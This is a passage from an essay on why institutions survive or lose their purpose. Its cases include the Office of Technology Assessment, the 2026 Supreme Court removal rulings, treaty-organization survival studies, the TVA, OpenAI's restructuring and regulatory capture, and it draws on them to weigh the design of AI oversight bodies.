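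In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut government. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, little by federal standards, but closing it let the new leaders show they were willing to cut Congress's own budget. In June 1995 the House voted to keep the office going with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending law provided only enough to close it. The office shut on 29 September 1995.

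Congress has never repealed the 1972 statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists in law, but it has no staff or money. Congress could revive it with an appropriation alone. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include it. That year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a larger science and technology team, which does some of the work the office used to do.

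The statute protected the OTA against repeal, which would have required a new law, but its opponents could defund it by leaving the money out of a spending law that Congress was going to pass anyway. Most of its protections were also aimed at the president, while the threat came from Congress, its only client and only source of funds. A second client that valued its reports, or a few years' funding in advance, might have given it time to find new supporters.

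### Removing the heads of independent agencies

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, before her term ended. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration told her that her continued service was inconsistent with its priorities, and did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct. The law on the FTC did not allow removal for that reason, and the Supreme Court had upheld that law in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

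On 29 June 2026, the Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will any senior official who exercises it. Under this reasoning, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court.

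The decision directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections for dozens of other boards and commissions probably no longer hold. Critics interviewed for *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) feared that presidents could use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal energy regulator.

The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. On the same day as the *Slaughter* decision, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that she could stay in office while she challenged her removal. It held that the president had to give her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and left the lower courts to decide whether he had sufficient cause.

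The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court based the exception on history. The first Congress created a national bank whose directors did not answer to the president, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as that bank's successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The *Slaughter* dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

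An American AI regulator that could issue rules or fine companies would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. A body that only tested models and published the results has a better argument for being exempt, since it would not enforce anything against private parties. But the Court has not defined the limits of executive power, and it seems to be looking for founding-era precedents, which an AI institute would struggle to find.

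The ruling also weakens protections that it did not strike down. A fixed term is now only a maximum if the president can end it early. A party limit still caps the number of commissioners from the president's party, but the president can dismiss the others and leave their seats empty. Lewis's estimates for both protections come from a period when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law, so they probably overstate their effect today. At-will removal may help some agencies survive, since a president who can replace an agency's leaders has less reason to abolish it, although an agency that keeps its name and staff this way could still lose its mission.

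Congress can still require Senate confirmation and set the procedures an agency must follow. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a board can act. If a five-member board needed four votes, the president's three appointees could not act without a member of the other party. But a president could then paralyse the board by dismissing the minority members, and a president hostile to a board that restrains companies might want to do so.

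### The democratic objection

Critics of insulation argue that elections should change what the government does, so unelected officials should not be able to refuse when voters choose a president who promises to redirect their agency. Chief Justice John Roberts made a historical version of this argument in *Slaughter*. *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (Lucas and O'Neil, 2026) quotes his account of the Constitutional Convention, where some delegates wanted a council to hold executive power but the supporters of a single president won.

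Lewis's findings suggest that the problem gets worse over time. If insulated agencies outlive the others, they make up a growing share of the government, and each new president controls less of it than the last. A coalition that insulates an agency because it expects to lose the next election is deliberately limiting what the winners can do.

One reply is that voters elect the legislature too. According to Lewis, protection from the president keeps an agency closer to Congress, which can still change the agency's law or budget. Voters can therefore still redirect the agency, though more slowly. This reply is weaker for an agency with its own income, because Congress then loses its yearly opportunity to intervene.

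Defenders also argue that Congress gave agencies power on the understanding that they would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who sided with Trump, and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control the agencies. Removing the protection but keeping the powers gives the president authority that no legislature clearly chose to grant. Congress could take the powers back, but Gorsuch pointed out that it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

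The third defence is that voters may want some decisions protected from electoral pressure. A government can gain from low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to its successor, which is a common argument for independent central banks. Safety testing can have a similar problem, since the cost of delaying a product is immediate and the accident that testing prevents may be years away. Slaughter made a broader case, telling NPR that it was vital for the Court to preserve her agency's independence.

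These replies make a much stronger case for protecting a body's findings than for protecting the policy that follows from them. How an AI model behaved in a test does not depend on who won the election, and a minister who can suppress the result leaves voters less able to judge the government. But voters can reasonably change their minds about how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. Some critics would go further and put a sunset clause in the founding law, so that the body ends on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

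## Broad membership and technical usefulness in treaty organizations

Researchers define an international organization as a body created by at least three states, with a permanent secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. Because it belongs to many governments, no single legislature can end it the way Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment, by leaving its money out of one spending law. A treaty can therefore offer some protection against political turnover, but members can still leave, stop paying or stop attending, and many international organizations have ended as a result.

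### How treaty organizations die

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) and the statistical study that preceded it tracked 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 51% of them died within two decades of founding.

The 23-year average excludes organizations that still exist. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, accounted for them in a sample of 150 organizations and found a median lifetime of about 65 years. That is more than three times the half-life of the American agencies Lewis studied, but far less than the lifetime of the Benedictine abbeys.

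International lawyers distinguish five ways in which these organizations end.

| How the organization ended | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new body with a different mandate or membership succeeded it | 61 | League of Nations, 1946 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 | Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| It fell into disuse, with no activity for ten years | 48 | Conference of Independent African States |
| It merged with another body or became part of one | 40 | Two European space organizations, which formed the European Space Agency in 1975 |
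| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

These figures add up to 211, so seven deaths are unaccounted for. In nearly half of the cases, another organization took over at least some of the work, much as with the American companies and agencies. States therefore replace organizations more readily than predicted by most theories of international cooperation, which hold that founding a new body is so expensive that governments will put up with a mediocre old one.

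The deaths also came in waves, as they had among abbeys and universities. About 19% of existing organizations died in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. The rate fell to 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

### Which organizations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimated how an organization's hazard rate varied with its region, function and size. European organizations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and African and American organizations about six times. The results for Asia and the Arab world were too uncertain to interpret, because those organizations are few and young.

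The sevenfold figure probably overstates the benefit of being global. Without adjustment, 41% of regional organizations died, compared with 28% of global ones. The model also separately measures whether membership is open to every state, which overlaps heavily with region because 94 of the 110 global organizations are open to all. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, reran the model on 485 organizations, counting only deaths that left no successor. In their version, being European multiplies the risk by about 8.5, but restricting membership by geography divides it by about 5. Most European organizations have both features, so the two estimates together put their risk at about 1.7 times that of a global organization open to all.

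The same model gives these estimates for function.

| Main function | Risk of death, compared with an economic organization | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 0.17 times as high | Fairly good |
| Technical or scientific | 0.47 times as high | Fairly good |
| Social (health, education, human rights) | 0.74 times as high | No clear difference |
| Judicial | 1.3 times as high | No clear difference |
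| Security | 1.8 times as high | Weak |

Technical organizations such as the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures do work that members need every day and that seldom decides an election or a war. When a technical body closes, a new one usually takes over its work. Security organizations depend on a particular set of alliances and rivalries, and once those change, there may be no demand for a replacement.

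General-purpose organizations can turn to another task when one loses support. Global membership also protects an organization, because when one region is in crisis, members elsewhere still want the service. The many short-lived commodity groups had neither advantage. The Union of Banana Exporting Countries, which lasted from 1974 to 1996, and the Association of Tin Producing Countries, which lasted from 1983 to 2001, each depended on the market for a single product.

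Organizations with more members were also less likely to die. A large membership brings more money, staff and contacts, so it may well protect an organization. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that the causation could be reversed, because successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them. The analysis used the last recorded number of members, which makes this problem worse.

The First World War offers a somewhat cleaner test because it hit all the organizations at once, when most were still young. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 had died by 1929. Among technical bodies, 11% died, compared with a third of the social ones. European organizations were more than four times as likely to die as global ones. The survivors had about twice as many members as those that died.

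Of the 31 organizations that survived that war, 14 still exist. The 31 had an average of 18 members in 1914, and the remaining 14 had an average of 125 in 2015. Most of those members joined after the organizations had proved they could last, which is the reverse causation described in the warning.

Technical organizations could still be drawn into politics. A conference founded in 1882 to standardize European railways dealt with matters such as exchanging rolling stock, but because armies moved by rail, France and Germany fought for control of it. The conference was deadlocked from 1914 and dissolved in 1938. An international body that tests AI models could face the same trouble if its members come to see those models mainly as military assets.

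### Treaty design and the size of the secretariat

Treaty negotiators often work hard to make an organization flexible enough to adapt to changing circumstances. Debre and Dijkstra tested whether such flexibility helps. They recorded whether each founding treaty allowed members to withdraw, left the mandate vague, provided for amendments or an expiry date, and let a majority make decisions. They compared these features with the size of the secretariat, the organization's permanent staff.

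Flexibility made no clear difference overall, though majority voting, the one partial exception, was associated with a higher risk of death in the first decade and a lower risk later. Organizations with more than 50 staff had about a ninth to a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones had, depending on the period covered. Wars between members, falling national incomes and the number of member states had no clear effect.

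The evidence on staff is weaker than these figures suggest. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the missing numbers were for organizations that had failed. When Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they counted the secretariat as small. An organization could therefore be counted as small partly because it had died and been forgotten. They also added several prominent organizations that still exist, including the UN and NATO, to the random sample. They did check older yearbooks and found that few organizations crossed the 50-person line while they existed, so shrinkage before death is unlikely to explain the whole result.

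Their findings on membership conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's, possibly because their sample contained only 36 deaths, too few to detect a moderate effect. Another possible reason is that members pay for staff, so membership may explain little once a model accounts for staff. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, using a larger dataset, again found that organizations with more members had a lower risk of death, but their data had no measure of staff. Broad membership probably does protect organizations, though some of the effect may come from the secretariat that members fund.

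The two studies also seem to disagree about shocks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death, while Debre and Dijkstra found that their measures of outside pressure explained very little. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that shocks mostly end organizations with small secretariats. Only four organizations with large secretariats in their sample had died, and three of those deaths followed German rearmament, the Second World War and the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

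In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) looked for every major organization that had died since 1815. They counted an organization as major if it had at least 50 staff, included half of the world's states, or had strong powers such as a court. In the standard dataset, 10% of major organizations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. After checking individual cases, they raised the number of major deaths from 16 to 21, which would put the share at about 14%.

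| Main cause of death | Organizations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| States wanted a more ambitious system after the Second World War | 6 | League of Nations, International Institute of Agriculture |
| The leading state declined | 3 | Warsaw Pact, Council for Mutual Economic Aid |
| The task was finished, or the mandate expired | 3 | International Refugee Organization |
| A competing organization | 2 | Western European Union |
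| Privatization | 2 | International Telecommunications Satellite Organization |
| Mismanagement, war in the host country, or a quarrel between members | 3 | Arab Maghreb Union |
| Cause not established | 2 | European Atomic Energy Community |

The two organizations in the last row may not have ended. One of them, a commission to protect the river Moselle from pollution, still has a working secretariat in Trier. The list is short, and several of the bodies on it ended because a successor was ready or the job was largely done. Neither kind of ending is much of a failure if the standard is keeping a mission alive.

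### Organizations that exist but do little

All of these studies count an organization as alive if it meets minimum conditions, which can be as little as one full meeting in ten years. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) measured whether international economic organizations were still doing anything. In its sample, which runs from 1950, about 52% were functioning, 38% were "zombies" that formally existed but made little or no progress on their mandates, and 10% were essentially dead. So about two in five of the economic organizations that a survival study would count as alive were doing very little.

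Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and carry out policy without constant approval from members. This fits the result on staff numbers and suggests that staff quality and freedom to act also matter. But talented staff may prefer to join organizations that are already doing well, which would produce the same pattern.

Deciding when an organization has died is hard because a dormant one can become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped convening in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and reportedly resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre nevertheless list it as dead because its leading body had gone more than ten years without a full meeting, although its secretariat remained open. In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its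 own past record, which would reveal a decline long before ten years had passed without a full meeting.

Members may tolerate a zombie organization, one that survives without doing its job, because it costs little and closing it would require a negotiation that nobody wants to start. Its survival benefits the staff but harms the mission, because governments can cite the organization as a reason not to create one that works.

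### How secretariats keep their organizations alive

The staff of an international organization have strong reasons to keep it going. Many believe in its work, and the political scientist Susan Strange pointed out that they also have generous pensions to protect. They have three main ways to keep the organization alive.

One way a treaty organization can last is by maintaining something its members would find hard to rebuild, such as technical records, trained specialists or established procedures. After the Cold War, NATO no longer faced the enemy it had prepared for, but its members still valued its command structure and habits of cooperation. Such assets help only if they suit more than one purpose. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, but its main assets were refugee camps in western Europe, and its members had little use for the camps once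 most of the refugees had left.

Secretariats also find new tasks. UN officials helped make peacekeeping a central part of the organization's work, although the UN Charter does not mention it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness, but its staff then gave it a new role managing international capital flows and lending to rich countries. Gray notes that an organization can persist this way even if cooperation in its original field has stopped. Sociologists call this goal succession, and it can keep an organization alive even as its mission suffers.

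The third method is to recruit allies. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to raise their contributions and kept operating. NATO officials worked with American politicians who wanted the alliance to act outside its members' territory. Allies can also include charities and companies, so a secretariat with many allies has more places to seek help when a member turns against it.

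These methods work only if the organization has staff who can use them and its most powerful members are not determined to close it. The International Refugee Organization had plenty of staff, but the United States, which was paying more than half of its costs, wanted it to end. Its successor, the UN refugee agency, started with an administrative budget of $300,000, compared with $4.8 million for the old organization.

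### The Rhine commission

The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine dates from the peace settlement of 1815 and is the oldest international organization still operating. It writes detailed rules for shipping on the river, which its members put into national law. It has also had to keep the river navigable, and merchants in several countries depended on it.

The Rhine runs through some of the most fought-over land in Europe, but after each major conflict governments kept the commission and changed its membership. France lost its place when Germany took Alsace in 1871. After the First World War the victors readmitted France, added Belgium, Italy and Britain, and moved the headquarters from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg in France.

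In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the Rhine commission and from similar commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, the other three never met again, but the Rhine commission survived. All four dealt with shipping, so a useful technical function cannot explain the difference. The Versailles treaty had created the Elbe and Oder commissions less than twenty years earlier, while the Rhine commission had more than a century of rules and expertise. Geography probably mattered too, because France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland still needed the Rhine after Germany left. The United States joined the Rhine commission after the Second World War and withdrew in 1964, with no apparent effect on its survival.

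### The telegraph union

Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865. Until then, national networks used different equipment and charged different rates, and clerks at some borders had to write out each message and hand it across. The union set common rules and tariffs. In 1868 its members created a permanent bureau in Bern, which collected statistics, circulated technical information and published a journal.

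The bureau was small, but it allowed the union to take on each new technology. The union adopted its first rules for the telephone in 1885. When governments signed a separate radio treaty in 1906, they asked the Bern bureau to administer that as well. In 1932 they combined the telegraph and radio agreements and renamed the union the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). It became a UN agency after the Second World War and later began allocating radio frequencies and orbital positions for satellites.

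The telegraph has almost disappeared, and an organization tied strictly to it would have too. The ITU's members kept its underlying purpose, making national communication systems work together, and openly changed the treaty as the equipment changed. Members also have an unusually strong reason to stay, because radio signals cross borders and a country that ignored the agreed frequencies would suffer interference along with its neighbours. Few subjects put that much pressure on states to cooperate, which limits how far the ITU's record applies to other technical bodies.

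### The ILO and the League of Nations

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets standards for working conditions. The Versailles treaty created it in 1919 as part of the League of Nations system, and it depended on the League for its budget. Both had their headquarters in Geneva when the Second World War began. The ILO outlived the League, and comparing the two shows how much the choices of members and staff can matter.

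The ILO had a broader base of support. Employers' and workers' representatives vote in it alongside governments, so it had allies in each country besides the ministry that paid the dues. The United States, which never joined the League, joined the ILO in 1934, giving it a powerful member with no stake in the League's survival.

The heads of the two secretariats also behaved differently. Joseph Avenol, who led the League, did little to defend it as the great powers settled disputes elsewhere. On the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938, he was planting trees on the lawn of the League's headquarters. He resigned in 1940. Some of the remaining officials moved to Princeton, London and Washington, while others stayed in an isolated Geneva. That same year the ILO's director, the American John Winant, moved a working core of his staff to Montreal, where they continued to publish and advise governments.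 In 1941 they held a conference in New York.

In 1944 the ILO's members adopted the Declaration of Philadelphia, which restated its aims for the postwar world. They then amended its constitution to remove its ties to the League of Nations, and in 1946 it became the first specialized agency of the UN. The Soviet Union, expelled from the League in 1939, was hostile to both the League and the ILO, but it could not prevent the ILO's survival.

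The League had a much harder task, since its members had created it to prevent war. It had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. Dijkstra and Debre argue that governments went to the trouble of building a new organization because they wanted a fresh start, and because the Soviet Union and the United States would be more willing to join a new one. The UN still took over the League's buildings, its archives, and about 200 of its officials. Better leadership might have preserved more of the League's work, but it probably could not have saved the League itself.

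### When members leave

States have announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organizations since 1913. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether these withdrawals led to the organizations' deaths. They found no clear effect when an average member left or when several members left at once. In 40% of cases, the state that withdrew eventually rejoined. Only 7% of the organizations that died had ever had a member withdraw, so most died after their members collectively lost interest.

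The results depended on which state left. After a founding member withdrew, an organization's risk of death in the following year was about five times as high. The study includes 74 such withdrawals, and only about 0.7% of organizations died in a typical year, so this estimate probably rests on about three deaths. Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing. Several left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, but the collapse of the Soviet bloc caused both their departures and the pact's end.

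More surprisingly, organizations seemed less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. The estimated risk in the following year is practically zero, meaning no organization in the data died in that year. But the data include only 100 such withdrawals, and at the ordinary death rate we would expect fewer than one death. Chance alone would produce a zero about half the time. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, but an organization that a powerful state had joined was probably sturdier than most to begin with. The finding is good evidence that these exits are seldom fatal, but not that they help organizations survive.

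When a large member leaves a treaty organization, the remaining members can sometimes make up for the loss. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money. The International Bauxite Association could not make up for the loss of Australia, which announced its departure in 1991. Australia mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and a producers' group could do little to influence the market without it. The members soon decided to dissolve the association. An AI oversight body would be in a similar position if it lost the country where most of the leading developers are based, because other members could replace the money but not the access to those developers.

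By von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's count, the United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died. It later rejoined six. The count seems to omit the International Tin Council, which the United States dropped out of in 1982 by not signing a new treaty, and which closed in 1990.

The latest withdrawals are on a larger scale. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the exit took effect a year later. In February 2025 he ordered a review of every international organization the country belonged to. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) places that review among recent high-profile exits. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 it announced withdrawals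 from 66 more bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. They included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and small groups such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

So far the clearest effects have been on money and staff. The WHO's remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than planned, and agreed to raise their dues by 20%. The organization also planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff by mid-2026. This resembles what happened to the industrial development organization. A body as large as the WHO will very probably survive.

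It is too early to know about the others. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost its first founding member in 1965 and lasted until 1985. The United States also helped found many of the bodies it is leaving, so the two statistical results have opposite implications for its withdrawal. The earlier American exits were spread over nine decades, so the remaining members usually had one gap to fill at a time. Now the same few governments would have to fill dozens at once, and the gaps at small organizations with few staff are the most likely to go unfilled.

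## How surviving organizations lose their purpose

An organization can survive wars, hostile governments and the loss of its largest members, and still stop doing what its founders wanted. Some survivors do almost nothing, like the international economic organizations that Gray called zombies. Others stay busy pursuing somebody else's aims or maintaining themselves.

### When upkeep and rules become the aim

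In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why small groups of leaders end up controlling democratic movements. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which aimed to replace capitalism. A large party needs full-time officials to collect dues, edit newspapers and run campaigns. The officials soon know far more about the party's business than the members do and control much of what members hear. They also depend on the party for their living. A confrontation with the government might advance socialism, but they could lose their offices, funds and newspapers, so they grow cautious. Michels concluded that the party, which began as a means, becomes an end in itself, a change sociologists call goal displacement.

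The party faced such a choice three years later, in August 1914, when its members of parliament voted to fund the war after years of opposing militarism. Fearing a ban, its leaders had already sent two colleagues to Switzerland with party funds. Protecting the organization was one motive for the vote, but many Social Democrats also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia.

Michels thought this would happen to nearly every organization. The best-known exception is a union of American printers, which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two permanent parties competed for the union's offices, and officials who lost an election could go back to printing, which paid nearly as well. Leaders who would lose little income by leaving office have less reason to put the organization's safety ahead of its purpose.

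Rules can displace a purpose even if nobody is protecting a job. Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* explains how. An organization makes rules so that its staff act reliably, and it promotes people who follow them. Over time, staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where they defeat the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because the law required five years' continuous residence, and he had been away in Antarctica with Byrd's expedition.

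An outsider can often spot this kind of displacement when managers report how many inspections and forms were completed but say little about whether anyone is safer. Measuring results would help, but a body that exists to prevent rare disasters has few results to measure, because most years would pass without a disaster anyway. One remedy is to plant known faults and count how many the staff find. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that counts of screened passengers would not have revealed.

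### Allies who bring their own aims

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and restore farmland in a poor part of the South. Private power companies fought it from the start, so it badly needed local allies, and its leaders promised to work through the region's existing institutions. The sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork there in the early 1940s and described the results in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

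The TVA handed most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents. These agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers. The colleges and the lobby then defended the TVA in Washington, but they also shaped what it did. Its fertilizer programme favoured farmers who were already doing well and did little for tenants or for the Black agricultural colleges. Their influence then spread beyond farming. The TVA had at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public use, but its agricultural staff, who shared the colleges' dislike of public land ownership, got that policy cut back.

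Selznick called the process co-optation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to head off a threat. Sometimes the outsiders get a visible role but little power, as on many advisory committees. At the TVA, the farm interests got real power without a matching formal role, which is more dangerous and much harder to see. An organization chart wouldn't have shown it, so an observer would have had to notice that the TVA kept changing its position on matters the farm lobby cared about, including some unrelated to fertilizer.

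The bargain may still have been worth making. The electricity programme, run by different managers, stayed close to its original purpose, and the farm lobby's support probably helped protect it. Selznick did not think every concession was fatal. In *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), a talk marking the book's fiftieth anniversary, he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals.

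*Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA, puts more weight on open conflict than Selznick does. In 1938 President Roosevelt dismissed the TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, after a long feud between Morgan and his two fellow directors. One of them, Harcourt Morgan, was a former president of the University of Tennessee who oversaw the farm programme. On this reading, the colleges' allies had won a fight inside the TVA, and gradual accommodation explains less of its drift than Selznick suggests. On either account, keeping the electricity programme separate limited the damage.

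### Dependence on funders: OpenAI

Funders can redirect an organization too, especially if its work becomes far more expensive than its founders expected. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Its founders said that not needing to make money would help it focus on that mission.

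Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* traces how funders' influence over OpenAI grew. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, but it accepted a cap on its profits and got no seat on the nonprofit's board. In late 2024 other investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company.

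That December OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a revised plan on 28 October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares the three structures.

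| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Structure since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a shareholder's vote | Appointment of the company's directors, and safety decisions, including a power to halt releases |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
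| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Perhaps 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises at least tenfold |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the mission has not changed and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. The new form lets the company raise capital and attract staff, and the Foundation shares in its growth. This argument has some force, because a laboratory that could not pay for computing power would have had little influence over how anyone builds AGI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and $167 billion in assets at the end. It gave away about $41 million that year, though most of the wealth arrived in the last ten weeks.

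Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than the original proposal but objected that OpenAI had elevated its commercial goals "from means to end." Outside safety and security, the company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, for example when they decide what to lobby for. The Foundation can replace those directors, but this power means little when most of them are also its own directors. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards at first and, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of 11 did a year later.

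Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, doing this without the Foundation's votes would have required about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft's. That percentage will fall if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

Ebrahim found that OpenAI's latest tax filing leaves out two phrases from its earlier mission statement: that AI should benefit humanity "safely", and that OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The removal of the second phrase is stronger evidence of drift, because that phrase described the main reason for being a nonprofit. The removal of "safely" attracted more attention, but the goal in OpenAI's original application for tax exemption, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), did not contain the word either, and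 the attorneys general still require the company to follow a charter that includes long-term safety. Ebrahim also argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping 26% of the shares. This overstates the loss, because the nonprofit's control comes from its right to appoint directors, not from the number of shares it holds.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether the organization had abandoned its purpose (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust. They replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

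OpenAI openly changed its structure but said its purpose was the same, so whether it has drifted from that purpose depends on what it does when safety and revenue conflict. The clearest evidence that it hasn't drifted would be the Foundation's safety committee blocking or delaying a profitable release, which the committee can do even when the risk is within OpenAI's own limits.

The two attorneys general did more than anyone else to slow the change at OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Unlike the bishops at Vanderbilt, the two officials used their powers while they still had them, and they obtained advance notice of major changes in governance.

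Lévesque doubts that legal structure makes much difference, arguing that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest despite their different structures. If so, the cost of building advanced AI matters more than the wording of a charter. But three competitors are a small sample, and the pressure they share could hide a modest effect of structure.

### Capture by the regulated industry

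A regulator deals every day with the companies it regulates and only occasionally with the public. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that commissions therefore go through a life cycle. Anger at some abuse builds for years until legislators create a commission. The young commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and it faces well-funded opponents in court. Voters assume the new law has solved the problem and stop paying attention. The commission then has few supporters outside the industry, so it avoids conflict and relies on precedent. In old age it mostly protects the industry's existing position, until a scandal forces reform.

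Bernstein's work drew partly on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public while supervising very little, and that with age it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have treated this letter as proof of capture, although it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

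In 1971 the economist George Stigler went further than Bernstein, arguing that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and costs each of 10 million customers $5 a year, while ten established firms share the $50 million. Each firm gains $5 million, so it will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over $5. In Bernstein's account, a regulator starts out serving the public and drifts, so renewed public attention might bring it back. Stigler's theory describes regulators that never served their stated mission, so they have no earlier public service to return to.

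Stigler thought that researchers should infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The trouble is that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter standard. A researcher who alleges capture should:

- define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
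- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Even their strongest candidate, the board that controlled entry to the American airline market until deregulation, falls short on the last point.

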